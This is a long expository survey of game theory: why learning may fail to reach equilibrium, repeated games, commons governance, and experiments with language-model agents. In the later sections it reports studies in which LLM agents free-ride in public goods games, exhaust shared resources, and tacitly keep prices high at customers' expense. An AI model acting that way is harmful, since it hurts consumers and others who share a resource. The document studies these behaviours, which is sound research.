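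The theorem covers only smooth, deterministic rules that depend on nothing but the agents' current probabilities, and it requires small deviations from equilibrium to die out exponentially. It also doesn't apply to some families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, where an agent can infer a good deal about the other's payoffs from its own. Hart and Mas-Colell also point to a similar 1978 result about markets: no rule that adjusts each price without regard to conditions in other markets is guaranteed to find equilibrium prices. Scarf's cycling economy is therefore one case of a wider problem.

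### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise. But his proof gives no quick way to find one, so even agents that shared all the information about their payoffs might struggle to do so.

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems with fast methods. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) defines it through a puzzle called End of the Line. The puzzle is set in a building where each room has at most one door in and one door out, and all doors are one-way. You start in a room that has only a door out. The chain of rooms must stop somewhere, so a room with only a door in must exist, and you have to find an end of some chain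 other than your starting room. You can ask which rooms come before and after any room. But if room numbers have 100 binary digits, the building may have 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, and following the chain could take longer than the age of the universe.

A problem is in PPAD if a fast procedure can translate it into this puzzle. By 2009, computer scientists had proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even with two players. A fast method that worked for every game would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly, which would mean that P = PPAD. Most experts believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The result also limits learning. If simple learners always reached equilibrium quickly, a computer could find an equilibrium quickly in any game by simulating them.

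Even an approximate equilibrium may be hard to find when there are many players. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and call an outcome ε-approximate if no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. Fast methods achieve an ε of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three, but as the number of players grows, the best known guarantee worsens towards 1, which every outcome satisfies. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, prove that no fixed ε below 1 is achievable by fast methods for every number of players, provided that End of the Line takes nearly exponential time. This holds even if a fixed share of the players may gain more than ε by switching. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude reported faster algorithms for 3-SAT, which would refute a similar hypothesis. Deng and colleagues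 explain that these results don't directly contradict the assumption their proof needs, which already allows for savings of that size.

Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved, without relying on such an assumption, that no way of adapting to past play quickly reaches even an approximate equilibrium in every game, as described in Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* (2017). This is because, in the hardest games, the information agents must exchange about one another grows exponentially with the number of agents.

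### Would unlimited time help?

Unlimited time doesn't guarantee that agents reach an equilibrium, even if they see all the payoffs, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) show in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*. They take a variant of rock–paper–scissors whose equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop. Because the space of all mixed strategies has no hole in it, a continuous rule that kept every point on the loop fixed and drew all other points steadily towards the loop would have to shrink a solid region onto it without tearing. That is impossible, just as a drumskin can't shrink onto its rim without a tear. Some starting points must therefore lead elsewhere. Small changes to the game yield others in which no rule converges, in this strong sense, even to approximate equilibria with an ε of up to about 0.09.

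Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, explain why the proof for exact equilibria needs both an unusual game and a demanding definition of convergence. The game is *degenerate*, meaning that its loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Almost every two-player game instead has a finite, odd number of separate equilibria. The definition requires agents to approach the loop as a whole and treats all its points alike. Without that requirement, agents could trivially converge in every game by picking one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it.

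That rule is useless as an account of learning, because agents would need to know the equilibrium before they started. Biggar and colleagues prove a formal version of this objection. They give a fast method for finding any equilibrium that lies on a given line. If agents could quickly compute even the first step of the straight walk, they could apply this method to the line in that direction and find the equilibrium. A fast way to compute such steps for every game would therefore imply P = PPAD.

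Their *Impossibility Conjecture* extends this to all rules, stating that if some rule converges in every game and each of its steps is quick to compute, then P = PPAD. The conjecture doesn't follow from the hardness of finding equilibria, since a rule with quick steps might still need exponentially many of them. The usual proof would query a supposed rule at a manageable number of points and work out an equilibrium from the answers. But Biggar and colleagues show that this can fail, because a convergent rule can imitate an ordinary learning rule near the queried points, where its steps provide no new information, and move directly toward an equilibrium everywhere else.

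The conjecture still appears to be open. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026), a November paper that Piliouras co-wrote, discusses the earlier work without reporting a proof or a refutation. It identifies a related obstacle to learning *local* equilibria, which are points where the payoff gradients give no player a direction for improvement. In one zero-sum game, each player picks three numbers between 0 and 1, and the local equilibria form a loop and one separate point. The obstacle remains after small changes in the payoffs if the target includes points that are nearly local equilibria, so it doesn't depend on the exact payoffs. It doesn't rule out methods that randomise or aim for one chosen equilibrium.

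### When simple learning works

*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that uncoupled agents need to remember only the last two rounds to reach a *pure* equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, wherever one exists. An agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between those rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks at random. Actions can stop changing only at an equilibrium, and the random choices eventually produce one.

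This is closer to blind search than to learning. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions. If only one is an equilibrium, the group has to play it twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) proves that more natural rules do well in most large games. It studies best-response play with *inertia*, in which each agent responds to the previous round with some probability and otherwise repeats its last action. Inertia separates the two jobs that kept switching servers at the same moment. If each moves with probability 1/2, every round has an even chance that exactly one of them moves, after which they stay on separate servers.

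The theorem covers games in which no agent is indifferent between two of its own actions and there are many more agents than actions per agent. Among such games that have a pure equilibrium, this rule finds one in all but a tiny fraction, which shrinks exponentially as agents are added. With many agents, almost every combination of choices leaves several of them wanting to switch actions, so play can escape nearly every cycle. Potential games can't explain the result, because they become extremely rare as the number of agents grows.

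But about 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence times and doesn't apply to games with few agents and many actions. Real markets and networks also aren't random draws from all possible games, so their structure could make convergence easier or harder than the theorem suggests.

### What the averages of learners converge to

Agents that never settle may still produce a stable pattern on average. Aumann's correlated equilibrium describes such patterns, and a traffic light illustrates the idea. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossroads. A driver gets 1 for crossing alone, 0 for waiting, and -9 in a crash. Without a light, either one driver always gives way or each crosses with probability 1/10, in which case each has an expected payoff of 0.

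If a traffic light shows each driver green half the time, each has an expected payoff of 1/2. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, and so would lose 9 by crossing. A driver who sees green expects the other to wait, and so gains 1 by crossing. In a correlated equilibrium, each agent sees only its own signal and does best to follow it.

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* asks for less. The agent must choose between following the pattern and committing to one fixed action before it learns its part. In symbols, if p(s) is how often the joint choice s occurs, then for every agent i and every fixed action t,

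Σ p(s) · uⁱ(s) ≥ Σ p(s) · uⁱ(s⁻ⁱ, t)

If the agents are no-regret learners, the record of their joint play approaches this condition. The left side is agent i's average payoff over the rounds played, and the right side is the average it would have earned by always choosing t. In the long run, a no-regret learner's average payoff is at least as large as that alternative. The learners don't need a traffic light because they all respond to the same history, which can correlate their choices. Some uncoupled rules even reach the stricter correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude, half-seriously, that there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the way agents reach it.

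These patterns can give players a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium. When best responses cycle in Shapley's game, one player wins every round, so each averages 1/2. Any fixed action would have won only a third of the time, so the cycle is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Its total payoff is 1, compared with 2/3 in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

They can also be worse than every Nash equilibrium. Suppose two agents exchange data through channel A or channel B, and each can install a security update. Each agent gets 4 if both use the same channel, plus 1 if it installs the update itself, plus 5 if the other agent installs it.

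| Pattern of play | Average payoff to each agent |
|---|---|
| Both update and always use the same channel | 10 |
| Both update and choose channels at random | 8 |
| Neither updates, and they alternate between A and B together | 4 |

Updating always adds 1 to an agent's payoff, so the agents update in every Nash equilibrium and each gets 8 or 10. But the last pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. An agent that always updated and used channel A would find its partner there only half the time and average 2 + 1 = 3. It therefore has no regret about getting 4, although in every round it would have done better to update and use the same channel.

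Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that coarse correlated equilibria can consist entirely of such dominated actions. Multiplicative weights would avoid this outcome, because updating earns more in every round, so its weight would keep growing relative to the alternative. A developer should therefore care which learning rule an agent uses, not just whether the rule satisfies the no-regret condition.

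### Stability and welfare

Learning agents can converge quickly to an outcome that is bad for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, fictitious play and multiplicative weights lead to mutual defection, just as best-response play does. In Shapley's game, play that never settles gives the players a higher total payoff than the equilibrium would.

Agents can earn a higher total and still go through long losing streaks. When Shapley's players use fictitious play, the latest run of the same outcome eventually makes up about a third of the whole history, so after a million rounds one player may have just lost 300,000 in a row. Both players have earned more on average than they would at equilibrium, but one that needs steady income could have gone bankrupt long before it started winning again.

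Learning can also steer agents away from bad equilibria, such as the one in which two users choose at random between identical links. If one user starts to favour the first link even slightly, the other does better on the second. Its move to the second link gives the first user more reason to stay on the first, so the two soon settle on different links.

Biggar and colleagues propose replacing equilibrium as the standard prediction for a game with a description of where a standard learning rule leads from each starting point, including any cycles. Welfare would then be an average over those destinations. From nearly every starting point, the two users end up on separate links, so the predicted load on the busier link is 1, even though the price of anarchy is 3/2.

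## When does repeated dealing sustain cooperation in a group?

Learning agents ended up defecting on each other in the prisoner's dilemma because they judged each action by what it earned in a single round. Agents that expect to meet again can also consider how defecting now will change the way others treat them later.

### How patient the players must be

Suppose two players follow *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Let the *discount factor* δ be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It can reflect impatience, or the chance that there will be a next round at all. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, cooperating forever is worth

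3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

So two players who care equally about all rounds can cooperate if there is always at least an even chance of another round. But they must not know which round will be the last. If both know that it is round 100, they will defect in that round, because no punishment can follow. Nothing they do in round 99 can then change round 100, so they will defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round.

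Milder punishments require more patience. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 0 in turn, which beats steady cooperation when δ is below 2/3.

### The folk theorem

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a much more general result. If two players are patient enough, any average payoffs they could achieve together can arise in an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold it down to. The players would actually carry out the threats that support this equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so any achievable pair of payoffs in which both exceed 1 qualifies. For three or more players, they add a condition, roughly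 that the players' payoffs can vary independently of one another.

The theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose Column always cooperates while Row defects in every other round. Row then averages 4 per round and Column 1.5. If Column ever refuses, both defect forever and Column gets 1 per round, so a patient Column accepts this. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. And if the players are sellers, the same threats can keep prices high at their customers' expense.

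Repetition therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Grim trigger is risk-dominant over permanent defection only if δ is at least 3/5. When δ is between 1/2 and 3/5, cooperation is an equilibrium, but defection is safer.

### Tournaments, mistakes and learning

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. Tit-for-tat, one of the simplest entries, had the highest total score, and it won again in a larger tournament whose entrants knew the first result. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, but it won overall because it got so many partners to cooperate.

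Those programs carried out their moves without error. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until another mistake interrupts them. If mistakes are rare but keep happening, the players spend about equal time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. Bendor, Kramer and Stout found in a noisy tournament in 1991 that more generous strategies outperformed tit-for-tat. In 1995, Wu and Axelrod recommended either leaving some defections unpunished or accepting punishment for one's own mistakes without retaliating. A pair that overlooks one defection in ten stops alternating defections after about ten rounds on average.

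Random behavior also raises the patience that cooperation needs. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that learn by trial and error and never stop experimenting. Each remembers only whether both cooperated in the previous round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the paper's formula gives a minimum δ of 0.5 without experiments, 0.56 if agents choose at random 10% of the time, and 0.64 if they do so 20% of the time. Above the minimum, apart from their experiments, agents can settle on either permanent defection or a forgiving version of grim trigger.

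How gradually the agents change their behavior affects how often they end up cooperating. If they switch at once to a best response, they reach cooperation from 1/4 of random starting points. If they adjust gradually, the share can be anywhere from 1/16 to 3/4. Suppose one agent always defects and the other plays grim trigger. Each would do better by adopting the other's strategy, so the outcome depends on who switches first. With instant switching, who goes first is random. With gradual adjustment, the agent with more to gain tends to go first. When the agents care a lot about the future and rarely experiment, the defector has more to gain, so they usually end up cooperating from this start. With other payoffs or less patience, gradual adjustment can favor defection.

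### Why large groups are harder

Economists study group cooperation with the *public goods game*, which Madmoun and Lahlou used. Players contribute tokens to a pot, which is multiplied and shared equally among them. With seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, a player gets back about 0.23 of each token contributed, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy. Yet each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes fully, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

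If everyone in a group of seven stops contributing forever after a single defection, cooperation requires a δ of about 0.56. A group of a hundred with the same multiplier requires only slightly more, 0.62, but the threat is much less practical there. If each member fails to contribute by mistake 1% of the time, a group of seven gets through a round without a mistake 93% of the time, but a group of a hundred only 37%. Grim trigger would also punish 99 people for what one other member did, and punishing only the culprit requires knowing who it was.

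Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to provide too little of anything their members share. Suppose a flood wall costs 300 and would save a valley 1,000. A farmer who owns half the land would gain 500, so she will build the wall alone. If a hundred farmers own equal shares, each would gain only 10, and nobody builds it. Olson proposed separate rewards for members who contribute or penalties for those who don't. Group size matters here mainly because it shrinks each member's share of the benefit. When Isaac and Walker kept each member's return on a contributed token fixed in a 1988 experiment, groups of ten contributed no less than groups of four.

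Garrett Hardin described the opposite problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), where people take too much instead of giving too little. If an extra cow earns its owner 1 and does 2 worth of damage to a pasture that ten herders share, the owner bears only 0.2 of the damage, so he adds the cow. If all the herders reason this way, they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought the solution was private ownership or some form of coercion.

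### What Ostrom found in the field

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that most real commons are not open to everyone. As *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, she compared irrigation districts, inshore fisheries, alpine pastures and forests, many of which had lasted for centuries under rules made by their users. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, so he had a reason to look for them. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was.

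Ostrom's cases show that communities can govern a commons, but not how often they succeed, because the cases were not a random sample. She drew eight design principles from them, most of which work only if members are known, watched or subject to sanctions. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) explains the first six principles, and *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026) includes the seventh.

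| Principle | What it involves | What it requires of members |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Defining the resource and who may use it | Known |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits that suit the state of the resource | Nothing directly |
| Collective choice | The people under the rules make them | Known, so that nobody votes twice |
| Monitoring | Checking both users and the resource | Known and watched |
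| Graduated sanctions | Penalties that match the offence | Known, watched and open to sanctions |
| Conflict resolution | An accessible way to settle disputes | Known |
| Recognised right to organise | Outside authorities accept the community's rules | Nothing directly |
| Nested organisation | Small groups within larger ones | Known within each group |

### AI agents with partners and in groups

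In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated.

| Setting | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One meeting | 7% |
| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 59% |
| A new partner each round, whose record is visible | 32% |
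| The same, plus the records of that partner's past partners | 23% |

When the researchers let the better-scoring models spread through the population, the figure for repeated meetings rose to 99%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also found a bias towards cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In *CoopEval*, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 80% or 90% made little difference. That is consistent with the theory, because all three values are above the 50% minimum for its prisoner's dilemma.

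Reputation should have worked as well in theory, but the models used it badly. They defected against partners who had just defected, yet they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so an agent gained little from a good reputation.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents at a time play the public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, agents chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could reward or fine each other. The researchers counted an agent as a free rider if it gave 5 tokens or fewer.

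| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, but reasoning alone doesn't explain selfish play. At medium effort, o3-mini did not free-ride, and the o1-preview figures come from a single run. Tewolde and colleagues later found that newer models defected in single meetings whether or not they reasoned first.

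The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. The researchers reshuffled the agents' names each round, so nobody could identify repeat offenders. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of simulated agents. Some models directed more punishment at those who gave more, and punishment aimed at the wrong agents is of little use to a group.

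*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found lower welfare in larger groups. Three models wrote strategies as computer programs, under instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. A simulated population of 512 users then tended to copy whoever earned more. Welfare ended at 57% to 91% of the possible range in groups of 4, depending on the game, but at only 4% to 23% in groups of 64, where selfish instructions dominated.

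This fits Olson's argument, including his point that each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. In the public goods game, a contributor got back half of what it gave in a group of 4 but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Small groups were also more likely to consist entirely of public-spirited agents, whom others then copied because they did well. Agents were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single anyone out.

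### AI agents that share a resource

The best-known commons experiment with language models is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each, the lake recovers only to 80 tons and everyone's sustainable share falls from 10 tons to 8.

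In the fishery and two similar settings, the best model at the time, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Most smaller models exhausted it almost immediately. When a greedy newcomer joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33%. Agents that could not talk overused the resource 22% more. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone exceeded a certain amount added four months to average survival. But the reminder gave them the sustainable limit, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate it.

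Newer models still drain a commons when they have no way to organise. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve that could hold 60 kWh. Each agent's goal was to maintain its own electricity supply, for which it needed 2.75 kWh a night from the reserve, or 11 kWh for the group. Agents could see the reserve but could not talk to each other or see what others took. The reserve refilled fastest when half full, so running it down below that level slowed its recovery.

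The agents preserved the shared energy store when it could replace 11 kWh or more per round. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, they emptied it or nearly did so in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 of 24. Small sacrifices could have prevented this, since the initial shortfall was less than half a kilowatt-hour per agent. Almost all the need for backup power came in the second half of the runs, so the agents reduced their own later supply.

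With more reasoning effort, the reserve's average shortfall below the level at which it refills fastest dropped from 46% to 10% for Gemini, while GPT and Grok showed no clear change. The researchers also calculated that self-interested agents would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 but drain it much as the models did with 0.90, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The models behaved as if they were impatient, although poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could lead to the same behavior.

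Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested Ostrom's principle of collective choice by letting agents in the GovSim fishery write laws as computer code and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted to the end without anyone starving was 52.5% without laws and 75% with them. With 40 runs in each condition and six comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, the share was zero without laws and 2.5% with them.

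The agents often thought of a solution, expelling one member, but rejected it. Laws that would expel a named agent made up 17% of proposals across the three levels of scarcity, and fewer than 2% of them passed. In a separate test, the same expulsion law won 8% of votes when the preview named the victim, and 55% when the expulsion was delayed so that the preview named nobody. Giving the group savings raised the success rate under scarcity to 27.5%, mostly because agents voted to share the savings and kept all five members.

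### Members that can be copied, renamed or reset

Some of Ostrom's conditions are easier to meet with software than with villagers. A server can record every request, and a program can adjust quotas as the resource changes. Her principles about membership and punishment are harder to apply, because they depend on each person having one body and a lasting name.

Suppose an agent can defect and return in the next round under a new name. If the others cooperate with newcomers, it earns 5 every round while honest agents earn 3. An entry fee of F makes this unprofitable if δF is at least 2, so the fee must be at least 2.5 when δ is 0.8. Honest newcomers also have to pay the fee, so a deposit that well-behaved members get back when they leave would be fairer.

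Copying undermines quotas and votes. If a fishery allows each agent ten tons, an operator can get twenty by running two copies. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, limits the influence of newcomers partly for this reason. Giving each operator one quota and one vote would address the problem more directly, provided that operators can't also disguise their identities. A group also can't rely on copies to look after one another, since the agents that drained the energy reserve were copies of the same model.

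An agent that loses its memory can't learn from a penalty. *Deliberative Curation* treats sanctions on such agents as a way to contain harm, for example by slowing down their requests. Deterrence is still possible without memory of past penalties if the agent knows the rules when it acts and cares about the consequences for its operator. But the group must keep the record of offences itself, and the penalty must fall on someone who can't escape it by restarting the agent.

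*Governance by Design* (2026) identifies a further gap in that Ostrom's communities could take stable, shared values for granted, and her principles include no method for creating or maintaining them. An operator can change an agent's goals overnight without changing its name or good record, so other members would need to know about such changes before relying on its past behavior.

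## Do pricing algorithms compete or collude?

Sellers who face each other every day also play a repeated game. They can cooperate by keeping prices high at their customers' expense, which economists call *tacit collusion* when the sellers have no agreement. Many companies now let software set their prices, and some have begun to use language models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

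### How patient must sellers be?

The standard model of price competition goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1883. Sellers with the same unit cost offer identical goods and set prices simultaneously. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally.

Suppose two shops sell a charger that costs them $2, and 100 customers will each pay up to $10. If both shops charge $10, each earns $400. If one charges $9.99 instead, it gets every customer and earns $799. Undercutting is profitable at almost any price above $2, so in a single round two sellers are enough to bring the price down to within a cent or two of cost. Real sellers often charge much more than cost. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to explain this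 gap, including repeated play.

Let M be the profit that a monopolist would make in each round. If n sellers all charge the monopoly price, each earns M/n per round, which is worth M/(n(1 − δ)) in total when δ is the discount factor. A seller who undercuts slightly earns almost M once. If the others respond by charging no more than cost forever, it earns nothing afterwards. Holding the price is therefore at least as good if

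M/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a δ of at least 1/2, five need 4/5 and ten need 9/10. M cancels out, so the condition is the same for any shared price between cost and the monopoly price.

Frequent price changes make the condition easy to meet. At an interest rate of 10% a year, sellers who set prices monthly are patient enough to collude in groups of up to about 126, and those who set prices daily in groups of up to about 3,800. Impatience therefore rarely prevents collusion in practice. Sellers must also notice each other's price cuts and settle on a high price without discussing it. If each of two sellers notices a cut only with probability ρ, the required δ rises to 1/(1 + ρ), or 2/3 when sellers miss half of all cuts. The folk theorem also implies that competitive pricing remains an equilibrium however patient sellers are, so only experiments and field data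 can show what pricing software will do.

### Q-learning sellers and their critics

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) ran the experiment that started the modern debate. Two sellers offered slightly different goods, so the more expensive seller kept some of its customers. Each unit cost $1 to make. The equilibrium price in a single round, called the competitive price below, was about $1.47, and the monopoly price was about $1.92. Most later experiments use this market or a very similar one.

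The sellers were *Q-learning* programs. Each one keeps a table of estimates of the profit each price will bring from now on, given the prices both sellers charged in the last round. After each round, it moves its estimate for the price it charged part of the way towards the profit it just made plus δ times the highest estimate given the new prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as the rounds go on.

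After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the sellers typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would earn compared with competing sellers. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. The seller that cut first usually lost more than it gained.

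Other economists doubted that such punishments explained the high prices. Lee (2026) summarises the dispute in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, showed that programs can end up at high prices because they explore too little. For example, a program might try a low price early on, while its rival is also trying random prices and happens to charge even less, and learn that the low price earns little. By the time the rival has settled on a high price, when undercutting would be profitable, the program has nearly stopped experimenting and does not discover this. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the outcome depends on whether the programs also learn what other prices would have earned.

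More recent experiments suggest that most standard learning programs eventually compete, but only after a very long time. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), seven such programs played each other and themselves in a market for identical goods for ten million rounds. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended with prices at or near cost. When both programs learned only from their own results, getting there took a median of about 600,000 rounds, or 68 years if sellers changed their prices every hour. Two programs that used their rival's prices to calculate what every other price would have earned needed at most 10,000 rounds, or about 14 months. Customers can therefore overpay for a long time even if no seller has learned to collude.

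### Regret that permits high prices

Whether pricing algorithms must compete depends on which kind of regret they avoid. Two ordinary no-regret algorithms, which only have to earn as much as their best fixed price would have earned, can keep prices high.

Suppose two sellers with no costs face one customer per round, who will pay up to $1. The sellers always charge the same price as each other, but it varies from round to round. It is exactly $1 in 37% of rounds, and for any p between 37 cents and $1, it is at least p in a fraction 0.37/p of rounds. The average price is 74 cents, and each seller earns half of that, 37 cents per round. A seller that always charged p instead would win the customer whenever the common price was higher, and would earn at most p × 0.37/p, which is also 37 cents. No fixed price would have earned more, so neither seller has regret.

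A *no-swap-regret* learner must also have nothing to gain from replacing every use of one price with another. The sellers above fail this test because a seller could have charged 99 cents each time it charged $1, and earned 99 cents in those rounds instead of 50. Maiti and colleagues prove that two no-swap-regret learners with equal costs can each earn at most what they would by sharing the market at a price one or two steps above cost. But ordinary no-regret learners can each sustain a fixed share of the monopoly profit whenever demand doesn't rise with price.

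The second result shows only that high prices are possible, and a particular learning program may never reach them. The profits that ordinary no-regret learners can sustain also shrink exponentially as sellers are added, and in numerical examples they are negligible with more than five sellers. With three or more sellers, two no-swap-regret learners are enough to bring the price down, whatever the others do. With only two sellers, both may need to be no-swap-regret learners.

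### Language models set prices

Q-learning programs are unlikely to do much harm in practice, because their training is slow and costly and competitors can exploit them. Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation.

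The researchers compared two prompts over 21 runs each. In one, they told the agent not to take actions that would undermine profitability, and in the other, they reminded it that a lower price usually leads to more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level under both. Under the first prompt, profits came close to the monopoly level and some prices exceeded it. The main result also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker effect in a replication with DeepSeek-V3.1, where prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

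To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by about 4 cents, where the monopoly markup was 92 cents. Notes about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. Notes about avoiding price wars therefore helped to keep prices up.

The evidence that they actually punished price cuts is thinner. Under the first prompt, a rival's price that was 10 cents lower in one round went with a price about 1 cent lower in the next, and with about 2 cents once the agent's own slow adjustment had run its course. By those averages, an agent at the monopoly price that permanently cut its price by 10 cents would still earn about 10% more. (Agents might react more strongly to a sudden cut than the averages suggest.)

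Bichler and colleagues show that whether the same model competes can depend on how its operator connects it to the market. They had Gemini 3 Flash agents sell identical goods in two set-ups. In the first, each agent set a price every round after reading a full history that included its rival's prices. Prices stayed high, and customers kept only 15% of the gains from trade. In the second, each agent read a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices. A program then used those probabilities to draw prices at random. Prices fell almost to cost, and customers kept 95% of the gains.

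In further tests in Calvano's market, the difference came mainly from what the agents could see. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agents were asked for probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, cut the extra markup roughly in half.

These markets also differ in whether high prices reduce total welfare. In the market for identical goods, the same number of customers buy at any price up to the limit, so a high price only moves money from buyers to sellers. In Calvano's market, a high price also drives customers away, and the high-price set-up lost 12.9% of the total welfare that competition would have produced.

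### Does collusion survive when sellers differ?

In most of these experiments, all the sellers were copies of one program. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents that differed in how much they were told to value future profits or in what they could see. The patient agents had a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 and the impatient ones had a δ of 0. The table gives average prices relative to the competitive price of $1.47.

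| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one impatient | +10% | +36% |
| One cannot see the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both impatient | 0% | −29% |

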